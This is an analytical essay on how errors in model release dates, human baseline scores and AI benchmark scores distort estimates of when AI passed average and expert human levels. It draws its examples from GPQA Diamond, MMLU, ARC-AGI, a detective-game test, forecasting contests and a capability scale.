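The variance of a date spread evenly over a gap of length a is a²/12. If the two dates are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the crossing time is

(a² + b²)/12.

With four-month gaps at both marks, the average delays cancel and the variance is (16 + 16)/12, or 2.67, so the standard deviation is 1.63 months. The true time can't differ from the measured time by more than four months, and it has a 95% chance of being within 3.1 months. The standard deviation is 14% of a one-year crossing and just over 1% of a ten-year crossing.

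Unequal gaps also bias the measured time. Suppose the lower mark was slightly above GPT-4's score, so that AI passed it during GPT-4's 352 days in the lead, and the upper mark fell in a typical seven-week gap. The measured time would be about five months too short on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 months.

Four months is a reasonable gap for a single developer, though a little long. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how long leading developers took to beat their own best scores, for use in a simulation of how AI companies respond to tests. The median was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.6 for Google and 4.75 for Meta. Records across all developers fall faster, with a median gap of seven weeks on Epoch AI's index. With seven-week gaps, the standard deviation would be only about 20 days.

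The gap around a particular mark is longer than these medians suggest because evaluators, including METR, skip some models, and because marks are more likely to fall in long gaps than in short ones. Suppose AI improves steadily and four successive gaps last 1, 1, 1 and 9 months. The median gap is one month, but three quarters of all possible marks fall in the nine-month gap.

The assumption that every date in a gap is equally likely becomes less reliable as the gap gets longer. Charniga and colleagues give the same warning for infections, which cluster late in a long interval if an epidemic is growing. For AI, the scores of the models on either side of the gap can help narrow down the date. If the scores are 39 and 60 and the mark is 40, AI probably passed it soon after the first model. An analyst can estimate the date by drawing a straight line between the two scores, but the estimate then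 depends on errors in those scores.

### If progress comes in jumps

One can object that AI did not pass the mark at some unobserved time between two models. If the best system scored 35 until July and the next scored 50, no system ever scored 40. The definition of a crossing date, taken literally, supports this objection.

If the objection is right, the (a² + b²)/12 term disappears, because the crossing date is the day the first model above the mark finished training. The release lag is then the only source of error. But the crossing time depends heavily on when companies happen to train their models. If a single model raised the best score from 35 to 50, it would pass marks of 40 and 48 on the same day, for a crossing time of zero. That would be correct for the models but a poor guide to how fast AI was improving.

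The truth is probably between the two views. A model improves during training, and developers save and use early snapshots, so some system may well have scored 40 for a while. Other companies may also have had unreleased models in the gap. If the uncertain period at each mark is one month instead of four, the standard deviation falls from 1.6 months to 0.4.

The right choice also depends on the question. The model's date is the right one for finding when an AI this good first existed, but a comparison with W / g should include the gaps, because that formula assumes compute grows continuously and gives the time a smooth trend would take. The choice matters less for recent language models than it used to. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that jumps between leading models are now smaller and more frequent than in GPT-4's time.

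### A wrong date in a virology series

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work with viruses and gives each AI score as a percentile among human experts. A commenter in an online discussion used these percentiles to estimate how fast AI was moving through the expert range. The commenter converted each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average expert.

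| Model | Date in the series | Another public date | Expert percentile | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 June 2023 | 6 November 2023 | 43 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 61 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 20 June 2024 | none | 69 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 October 2024 | none | 75 | 0.67 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 89 | 1.23 |
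| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 20 December 2024 (preview) | 94 | 1.55 |

The z-score rises by 1.73 from the first model to the last, over 685 days, or about 0.9 standard deviations a year. The commenter concluded that AI would match a virologist six standard deviations above average around 2030. Only about one person in a billion would be that far above average, so no one could check the forecast against a sample of real experts.

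But the first date is wrong. In its post launching the GPT-4 Turbo preview, OpenAI says that it released GPT-4 in March and opened it to all developers in July, so the preview came out after July. The preview's technical name contains the digits 1106, and Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, dates the event to 6 November 2023. The model's knowledge ran to April 2023, so its training could conceivably have ended around June, but the rest of the series uses public dates, not training dates.

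With the November date, the same rise takes 527 days, and the rate is 1.2 standard deviations a year. A five-month error in one date had made progress look about a quarter slower than it was. The slope of a straight line fitted through all six models changes slightly less, from 0.90 to 1.14 standard deviations a year. The forecast for the one-in-a-billion virologist moves from spring 2030 to spring 2029.

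Even November may be too early, because Epoch AI lists a later version of GPT-4 Turbo, released on 9 April 2024, and the series doesn't show which version was tested. If it was the April version, the rate from first to last is 1.7 a year, nearly double the original figure, even though every score is the same.

GPT-4 Turbo's wrong date doesn't affect the measured time between the 50th and 90th percentiles of experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the first model in the series above the 50th percentile and o3 is the first above the 90th, so the crossing time is the 14 months between their dates. Because both percentiles describe experts, this covers only the last part of the progress from average to expert skill.

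Correcting the date shrinks the gap at the lower mark from 259 days to 101. The gap at the upper mark, between o1 and o3, is 132 days. With the wrong date, the correction of (a − b)/2 adds 64 days to the 14 months, and the standard deviation is 84 days. With the right date, it subtracts 16 days, and the standard deviation is 48 days. Estimating the crossing dates by linear interpolation between the z-scores gives a shorter crossing of about 12.4 months.

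The series also mixes announcement and release dates. It uses the announcement date for Gemini 1.5 Pro but the release date for o3. Epoch AI gives 14 May 2024 as the release date of the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro it lists, and using that date shortens the measured crossing from 14 months to 11. But the series omits Claude 3 Opus, which was released on 29 February 2024 and was then the leading model on Epoch AI's index. If Claude 3 Opus would have beaten the median virologist, the crossing took about 13.5 months.

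## Who counts as an average or an expert human

The median virologist's score is far above what most people could reach, so it does not measure average human skill. Researchers setting a human baseline have to choose between a group's average, its median, its best member's score and a joint answer, and decide how much time, pay and help participants get. They also need enough participants, but some of the best-known baselines come from just one person.

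### Human scores on five tests

Analysts often use scores like these as marks for average or expert skill.

| Test | Human score | Whose score it is |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% | Online crowd workers |
| MMLU | 89.8% | Nobody's (the test's makers estimated it) |
| MATH | 40% | One university student who does not like mathematics |
| MATH | 90% | One winner of three olympiad gold medals |
| ImageNet | 81% | The median of five people |
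| ImageNet | 94.9% | One practised labeller |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% | People with doctorates, recruited after the test was finished |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | Experts who had helped to check the questions |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77% | The average crowd worker |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | A panel of people |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Hendrycks and colleagues, who published it in 2020, reported that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If the workers guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to only about 13% of the questions.

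The upper mark of 89.8% is an estimate, and nobody actually scored it. For subjects based on real exams, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score where they could find it, and they made educated guesses for the rest. Hardly anyone could reach that level in law, medicine and physics at once, so the mark represents a hypothetical group of specialists rather than one person.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) tested a few university students on 20 randomly chosen competition problems from MATH as a rough comparison. A student who did not like mathematics solved 8, and an olympiad medallist solved 18. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the first student's score on the whole test runs from 19% to 64%, and the medallist's from 68% to 99%. These intervals account for the random choice of problems but not for differences between students. The medallist's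 mistakes were all small arithmetic slips, and the paper puts expert performance at 100% given enough time. The expert baseline could therefore be 90% or 100%, depending on the time limit.

On ImageNet, the labeller with the 5.1% error rate labelled 1,500 images, enough to estimate that person's rate to within about one percentage point. But a second labeller, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. This difference is far larger than the sampling error for either person, and two people are too few to show how a typical trained labeller would perform.

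### Choosing questions by who got them right

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Rein and colleagues, who built the test in 2023, reported an expert score of 81.2%. OpenAI later recruited people with doctorates to take it, and they scored 69.7%. The leaderboard page *GPQA Diamond* (2026) gives this second figure for experts.

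Much of the difference probably comes from how the makers chose the questions. They had two experts try each question in a larger pool, and kept for the Diamond set those that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Suppose two experts each have a 70% chance of getting every question right. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on about 49. If the makers keep only those 49, the two experts have a perfect score on the finished test, but a third expert of equal skill would get about 70%. The published figure is below 100% because the makers also kept some questions that an expert had missed at first and then understood from the explanation.

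Choosing questions this way also lowered the non-experts' score. They could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question, yet they got only about 22% of the Diamond questions right, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An analyst who takes the expert and non-expert scores from the original paper therefore gets a human range that is too low at the bottom and too high at the top.

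OpenAI's figure is the better upper mark for a typical specialist, because the people who produced it had no part in choosing the questions. AI has since passed both figures, so the choice between 69.7% and 81.2% now affects only the date on which AI is judged to have crossed the mark. By 1 September 2026 the best model had scored 95%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models.

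### One person or a panel

The two human scores for ARC-AGI-1 differ because one describes individuals and the other a panel. ARC Prize has listed 77% for the average crowd worker and 98% for the panel. The panel's score is easily mistaken for the score of people in general. For example, *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) gives 98% as the success rate of human participants in general.

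Pooling people's answers raises a score quickly. If three people each solve 77% of the puzzles, and their failures are independent, 87% of the puzzles will be solved by at least two of them, and 99% by at least one. Real people tend to fail on the same hard puzzles, so the gain would be smaller, but a panel can score close to 98% even if none of its members does.

The o3 preview scored 76% in its cheaper run, just below the average crowd worker, and 87.5% in its expensive run, well above the average crowd worker but below the panel. Using the panel's score as the upper mark would compare AI with a group working together. That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether to replace a team, but poor for dating when AI matched an individual expert.

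### Five students and a detective game

Leelawat and Griffin's own test is one of the few for which researchers have calculated how much a small human sample matters. The test adapts *Watson & Holmes*, a board game in which players solve Sherlock Holmes mysteries. The player reads an introduction, then visits about 15 locations one at a time, finding new clues at each. After the introduction and after every visit, the player answers the same few questions about the case. The score was based on 37 questions across eleven cases. The publisher sells the cases only on paper, so AI models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

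An AI grader gave each answer 0 to 3 points. It agreed exactly with human graders 87% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (89%). The overall score averages the score for the final answers and the average score over all stages, so players who solve a case early score higher.

The human players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London. They earned the London Living Wage for their time, so they had no reason to rush, and the best player on each case got double pay for that case. Their overall scores were 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, so it had reached the average student if average means the mean (1.43), but not if it means the median (1.55).

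GPT-5 scored 2.10, well above the best player. To turn scores into percentiles, Leelawat and Griffin assumed that human scores follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the five players' scores. Under that assumption, GPT-4.1 is at the 53rd percentile and GPT-5 is at the 98th.

They then used a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain these percentiles were. They drew five players at random from the original five, allowing the same player to be drawn more than once, recalculated the percentile, and did this many times. They resampled the 37 questions and the five repeated runs of each model in the same way.

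| What the bootstrap varied | GPT-4.1, 95% interval | GPT-5, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1–82 | 93–100 |
| Questions | 34–71 | 90–100 |
| Runs of the model | 45–61 | 96–98 |
| All three | 0–91 | 86–100 |

GPT-4.1 could rank almost anywhere among the students. GPT-5's percentile looks much more precise, partly because the same difference in score covers fewer percentile points near the top of a bell curve. Going from the 86th to the 98th percentile takes about one standard deviation, as much as going from the 50th to the 84th.

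The 98th percentile also depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, since no player came within 0.3 points of GPT-5. Without that assumption, the human data show only that GPT-5 beat all five people. A model at the 55th percentile would do that 5% of the time, so the result rules out only percentiles below about 55 with 95% confidence. GPT-5 would have needed to beat 59 people out of 59 to show with the same confidence that it was above the 95th percentile.

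Errors in the marks matter more than the percentiles for dating a crossing. The five scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, so their average has a standard error of 0.35 / √5, or 0.16 points. The 95% interval for the students' true average runs from about 1.0 to 1.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.80 and Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model, scored 0.99, so either could be at the level of the average student.

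Leelawat and Griffin set their expert level at the 95th percentile of the same population. This level is harder to estimate than the average because it also depends on the spread of scores, which can only be estimated roughly from five people. Its standard error is about 0.26 points if scores are normally distributed. With 100 players whose scores had a similar spread, the standard errors would fall to about 0.04 for the average and 0.05 for the expert level.

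Even with better sampling, the students would still be young people who study computing at a leading university and answered an advertisement that mentioned detective cases, so their average is probably above that of the general public. A student at the 95th percentile of this group is very good, but may not solve cases as well as a professional investigator. According to the paper, AI rose from the students' lower quartile to about their top 5% over nine months of 2025. Those nine months cover a narrower range of skill than the range from an average adult to a professional.

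### Time, pay and tools

The five students took a median of 59 minutes per case, and taking 75 minutes instead of 50 was associated with a score about 0.60 higher. Leelawat and Griffin could not tell whether the extra time helped or whether abler players worked for longer. If time was the cause, giving everyone 50% more of it could raise the average from 1.43 to about 2.0, close to GPT-5's score. The researchers also suspect that paying the winner double discouraged players who thought they had little chance, and they suggest a more graded reward.

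Changing participants' pay or time can shift a human baseline as much as changing who is tested. Low effort lowers scores, so AI appears to reach average skill too early when the average baseline comes from poorly motivated people. The crowd workers' 34.5% on MMLU may be too low for this reason, although lack of knowledge probably explains most of the shortfall.

People normally work with calculators, search engines and colleagues, and many AI systems can now search the web or run programs. Letting both sides use all this help tests how well they do a job, while taking it away tests what they know or can work out alone. Either comparison can be fair, but it is hard to compare a score from people working from memory with one from a model that has web search.

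### What researchers disclose

Readers can correct for some of these problems if they know how a baseline was obtained, but often they don't. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers had obtained and documented them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites their work for the complaint that AI developers describe a model as above the human average without defining how expert the humans were.

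The detective tests that came before *Watson & Holmes* have similar gaps. Leelawat and Griffin write that True Detective's human accuracy of 40% to 60% comes from solve rates on a puzzle website. Its makers did not specify how many people those rates cover or what their backgrounds were. WHODUNIT has no human scores. DetectBench did have three people answer each of 250 questions, and they got 74% right.

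STREAM is a proposed standard for fixing this, developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers AI companies' reports on whether their models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a report with a human baseline should describe who took the test and how the researchers recruited them, give statistics on how they did, and explain any differences from the test the AI took. It should also describe how the researchers got people to perform, which would include time and incentives. A report without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

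Following the standard makes a baseline easier to judge but not necessarily good, because McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, not the quality of the test. For example, a company could test just one student and fully disclose this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the criteria and found noticeable differences, so the reporting still had room for improvement.

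Academic checklists cover less. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) examined the checklists of two major venues, ACL and NeurIPS, which ask authors to report the instructions and pay that human participants received. Of the 22 evaluation concerns the paper lists, 14 have no item aimed at them in either checklist.

Each person's score would be the most useful addition for measuring crossing times. Readers can use the five scores from *Watson & Holmes* to recalculate the average, median and spread, or to set a different mark, but they can't do any of this with a single figure like 34.5%.

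### A sample of educated adults

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a common population for the average-human baseline. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, divides human thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. For each faculty, a large sample of people would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States.

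They reason that a baseline should cover the full range of human ability, but that real-world work relies on knowledge people usually gain through schooling and develop fully as adults. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperformed. Beating the median on all ten faculties would mean matching at least half the sample on each.

This would be a large improvement on crowd workers or a handful of undergraduates, but the education requirement leaves out adults who didn't finish school. The median would probably be higher than that of all adults, so AI would reach it later. The size of this effect would depend on the country, since the share of people who finish secondary school varies widely. Researchers would also need to choose a country or set of countries before recruiting a "demographically representative" sample. They might accept the education requirement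 if they are studying the workforce, but would have good reason to drop it if they are interested in people in general.

The sample is much less useful for setting the upper mark. If one adult in 10,000 were a virologist, a random sample of 1,000 adults would have a 90% chance of containing none. The 99th percentile on a virology test would then be the score of a well-read amateur. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability, and they advise further scrutiny even of a system that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty. They also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. For specialised skills, researchers need a second sample of specialists, as in the virology test.

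The rule about equal tools is also difficult to apply. If a test of historical knowledge allows web search, it measures search skill instead of memory. Burnell and colleagues leave this to be decided for each test, but insist that people get whatever tools the AI is expected to use.

### Forecasters and bots on the same questions

Human baselines can also go out of date. The problem is worst in forecasting, where every question is about a future event and some periods are harder to predict than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with the general public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, so lower is better. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the leading models already outperformed the median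 member of the public, but the best of them, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081.

By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that the gap between AI and superforecasters was probably gone. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from those to later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this old baseline and argues that a new round with superforecasters, planned for the autumn, would only produce another baseline that ages in the same way. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound because the error in the extrapolated human score could be larger than the small gap between AI and superforecasters.

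A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* also objected that the test compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so matching it is harder than matching one expert.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids both problems by having teams of people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In early 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, the human team consisted of ten professionals whom Metaculus had chosen for their track records and clear explanations. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on 198 other questions. Picking the top ten bots on the shared questions instead would have favored lucky bots and overstated the AI team's skill, much as the choice of questions overstated the experts'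 skill on GPQA Diamond.

The teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from petrol prices to elections. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of those three days and could not see the professionals' forecasts. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

If an event happens, the bots' score for that question is

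100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots had put the chance at 63% and the professionals at 70%, the bots would score −10.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for every round so far.

| Round | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
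| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. Its p-value of 0.935 means a gap at least this large would appear 93.5% of the time if the teams were equally good. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could really have been about 6 points better or worse than the professionals. Metaculus can therefore show that the large gap of mid-2025 has closed, but not which side is now ahead.

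The bots also did worse in mid-2025 than in late 2024, although AI models were improving. Chance could explain much of the decline, since the 95% interval for the fourth quarter of 2024 ran from −18.8 to 1. The questions also changed from round to round, and the professionals may have improved. Measuring people and AI together makes the comparison fair within each round, but it doesn't provide a fixed expert level for the whole period.

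The result also depends on whether AI is compared with a team or an individual. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, down from nine in the spring. AI has therefore roughly reached the upper mark if that mark is a professional team, but not if it is the best individual professional. Combining more bots would not have helped, since the combined forecast of all 274 scored −12.08.

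AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the summer Cup, the first time one had won. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people took the top two places in the spring, and that a Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. On 20 August, people still held second and third place behind a bot, according to the leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

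A place in the Cup is also hard to convert into a human percentile, because many entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring, one of Metaculus's own bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd when compared with only the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

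## How an error in a score becomes an error in a date

If a human baseline is five points too high, AI will seem to have passed human skill later than it did. How much later depends on how fast AI's scores were rising at the time. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the best models gained five points in about six weeks in late 2024 and early 2025, but later took more than seven months to gain as much.

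### Points divided by points per month

Suppose the best AI score is rising by v points a month when it reaches a mark. If someone raises the mark by e points, AI needs another e / v months to reach it, so

date error ≈ score error / speed of AI's scores.

If AI scores rise by 3 points a month, setting the human mark 6 points too high makes the measured crossing date two months too late. Errors in the AI's own scores have the opposite effect, so overstating them by 6 points makes the measured date two months too early.

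A crossing time depends on two marks, so some errors cancel. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the lower and upper marks, and v₁ and v₂ the speeds at which AI's scores pass them. The error in the crossing time is then

e₂ / v₂ − e₁ / v₁.

If both marks are set 6 points too high and scores rise by 3 points a month around each mark, both dates are two months late and the crossing time is still correct. But if scores rise by only 1 point a month around the upper mark, the upper date is six months late and the crossing time appears four months longer than it is.

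Because record scores rise in steps, a small error in a score may leave the date unchanged or move it by the whole time between two models.

### Two expert marks on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has two published expert scores, 69.7% and 81.2%. They differ mainly because researchers chose the experts and the questions differently. Epoch AI has run the test on most leading models, so its results show how much the choice of expert score matters.

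In Epoch AI's runs, the first released model to score above 69.7% was OpenAI's o1, at 76% to 77%. Epoch AI dates that version to 17 December 2024. The first to score above 81.2% was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84% and was released on 25 March 2025. Using the higher threshold moves the crossing date 98 days (3.2 months) later.

The rule gives nearly the same answer. The best score rose from 62% for o1-mini in September 2024 to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gain of 22 points in 6.4 months, or about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, the 11.5 points between the marks take 3.3 months. The close match is partly luck, since any mark from 63% to 75% would have the same December date. Drawing straight lines between the record scores gives a difference of 4.1 months.

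The dates also depend on who ran the test. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 73.3% for o1-preview, already above the lower of the two expert marks, but Epoch AI measured only 50% for the same model.

| Scores used | First above 69.7% | First above 81.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 17 December 2024 (o1) | 25 March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3.2 months |
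| Scores reported elsewhere | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | by 24 February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | up to 5.4 months |

The February date comes from Keenable's *Claude’s highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months*, which lists 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's runs of that model scored between 66% and 80%, depending on the settings.

Using OpenAI's score for o1-preview instead of Epoch AI's moves the date of the 69.7% crossing by 96 days, almost exactly as much as switching to the other human baseline. Even if an analyst recruited hundreds of experts to measure the human baseline accurately, the date could still be wrong by three months because of the AI's score.

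GPQA Diamond can't provide a crossing time from average to expert, because its non-experts did worse than random guessing.

### Flattening near the ceiling

Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve as AI improves. They rise slowly while the test is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again as few questions remain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this curve with the formula

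score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If capability grows at a steady rate r, a score s rises at a speed of α × r × s(1 − s). The speed is highest at 50%, where s(1 − s) is 0.25, and falls towards zero as the score nears 100%.

| AI's score at the mark | s(1 − s) | Date error from one point, compared with 50% |
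|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 times |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 12.8 times |

Progress on GPQA Diamond has slowed in this way. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects scores, lists 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon in a run that Epoch AI started in October 2026. The record had risen by about 12 points in nearly 19 months, or 0.67 points a month. At that rate, a one-point error equals a month and a half of progress, up from nine days in early 2025.

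Ordinary differences between testers are larger than that. In June 2026, according to LabIndex, the testing company Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.1%, while Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists it at 95.45%. The gap of 1.35 points corresponds to about two months. The model dates from February 2026 and still led Vals AI's list on 1 September. The record on that list had not risen for half a year, so the rule would require dividing by zero. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%.

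### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong and a capable model always loses those points, its score levels off at 95% and never crosses a mark above that. At a score of 90%, s(1 − s) then becomes 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.047, about half the 0.09 that applies with perfect keys. The same one-point error in the score therefore moves the date about twice as far.

Wrong answer keys can also change which model seems to be ahead. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a test on which DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before researchers revised the questions and the second-highest afterwards. An analyst using the original version could have missed a crossing.

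LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid, which would be 16 of the 198. The best model scores 96.4%, missing only about seven questions, so it would have to match the answer key on at least nine of those 16. That is possible if the mistakes in the key are predictable, such as common misconceptions, or if the model saw the answers in training. The estimate may also be too high. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious questions, which found independent support for a wrong key in only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

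Faulty questions can also make the human baseline too high relative to the AI's scores. The test's makers kept questions on which experts agreed with the answer key, so those experts would rarely have lost points because the key was wrong, while a model that answered such a question correctly would lose points.

### Human groups on one capability scale

Combining many tests can avoid the ceiling, because the hard tests still separate models that score near the maximum on the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the S-curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, giving each model one capability number on the scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. These numbers have no meaning on their own, so General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to the scale.

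The lab treated each human group as another model and estimated its capability from published human scores. It removed eight tests, including ARC-AGI, that are easy for people and hard for AI. It then fitted a straight line to the capabilities of the top three models at each date and found when the line reached each group's estimated capability.

| Group | Capability | Fitted crossing | Some of the scores behind it |
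|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 40% on MATH |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | none given | 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | 90% on MATH, 90% on GeoBench |

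AI took 29 months to pass from the average human to the single domain expert, while the line rose 1.99 units, or 0.82 units a year. The committee is 0.43 units above the single expert, and 0.43 / 0.82 is 0.52 years. Using the committee instead therefore moves the upper date about six months later, to November 2025, and lengthens the crossing time to 35 months. Measuring from the skilled generalist to the single expert would shorten it to 15 months.

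The speed has to come from the same fit as the marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 0.55 units a year for leading models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The two speeds aren't comparable, because the lab changed the set of tests and the zero point, which also changed the size of a unit. Dividing 0.43 by 0.55 would give more than nine months, but it would mix units from different fits.

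A single straight line can also hide changes in speed. Progress on the original scale sped up from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 after April 2024. An error of 0.2 units would therefore move a crossing date in 2023 by almost seven months but a crossing date in 2025 by only three and a half, so equal errors in the two marks would no longer cancel.

The change in speed also does not apply to every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. A speed measured on mathematics could therefore give badly wrong dates for work that is harder to check.

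### An interval that leaves out the human mark

The lab's projection for top performers has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. As the lab notes, this covers uncertainty in the trend of AI capabilities but not in the human score used as the mark. At 0.82 units a year, AI gains 0.34 units in five months, which is half the width of the interval. If the mark of 4.53 is wrong by more than 0.34 units, the corrected date falls outside the interval. An error of that size is smaller than the gap between one expert's score and a committee's.

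The mark could easily be that far off, because it rests on two scores. One is a top player's 90% on GeoBench, an image-based test. The other is the olympiad medallist's 90% on 20 MATH problems, which could reflect a true score anywhere from 68% to 99%. Turning a score into a capability means running the S-curve backwards:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α.

The log-odds are 0.75 for a score of 68% and 4.60 for a score of 99%. If α for this test were 2, those scores would be 1.9 units apart, or 2.3 years of progress. Combining the medallist's score with the GeoBench result would narrow the range, but probably not to the ten months of the published interval. The lab also lists the medallist's score under MATH Level 5, the hardest level, although the 20 problems came from the whole set. That would make the score too high as a Level 5 baseline and the projected date too late.

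The projection illustrates the method but is out of date. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published it in March 2026, using data in which GPT-5 was the strongest model, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

### When average people outrank experts

When the lab put the eight excluded tests back, average humans scored higher than both skilled generalists and domain experts. AI would then reach expert level before average level, so the crossing time would be negative.

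This happens because different groups took different tests. Most scores for average people come from common-sense tests, while most scores for experts come from difficult science tests. Difficulty on the scale is based on how badly AI models do, so a puzzle that any adult can solve may count as harder than a graduate chemistry question.

Suppose a common-sense test has a difficulty of 3, a science test has a difficulty of 2, and α is 1 for both. Average people who score 84% on the common-sense test get a capability of 3 + 1.66, or about 4.7. Experts who score 81% on the science test get 2 + 1.45, or about 3.5. The average people seem far more capable, although the experts would probably do at least as well on the common-sense test if they took it.

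The lab filled in some of the missing scores by assuming that skilled generalists and experts would score 100% on any test where average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then ranked above the average human again, which suggests that missing data caused much of the reversal. The average human still ranked too high, probably because average people have no scores on the hardest tests.

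Even complete data would not put people and AI on one scale. The formula predicts that whoever has the higher capability will score higher on every test, so no pair of capability numbers can explain why GPT-5 beats people on one test and loses to them on another. GPT-5 scored 85% on GPQA Diamond, against 22% for highly educated people from other fields. On VPCT, a test of simple physical intuition, it scored only 66%, while three volunteers scored 100%.

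A single number works much better for comparing AI models with one another than for comparing them with people. It explains an average of 71% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests with more than 25 results, and 81% on tests with more than 40. People's skills also follow a fairly predictable order, since someone who can solve advanced chemistry problems can almost always answer common-sense questions. But AI models often do well on the chemistry and badly on the common sense, which makes it hard to put them and people on the same scale.

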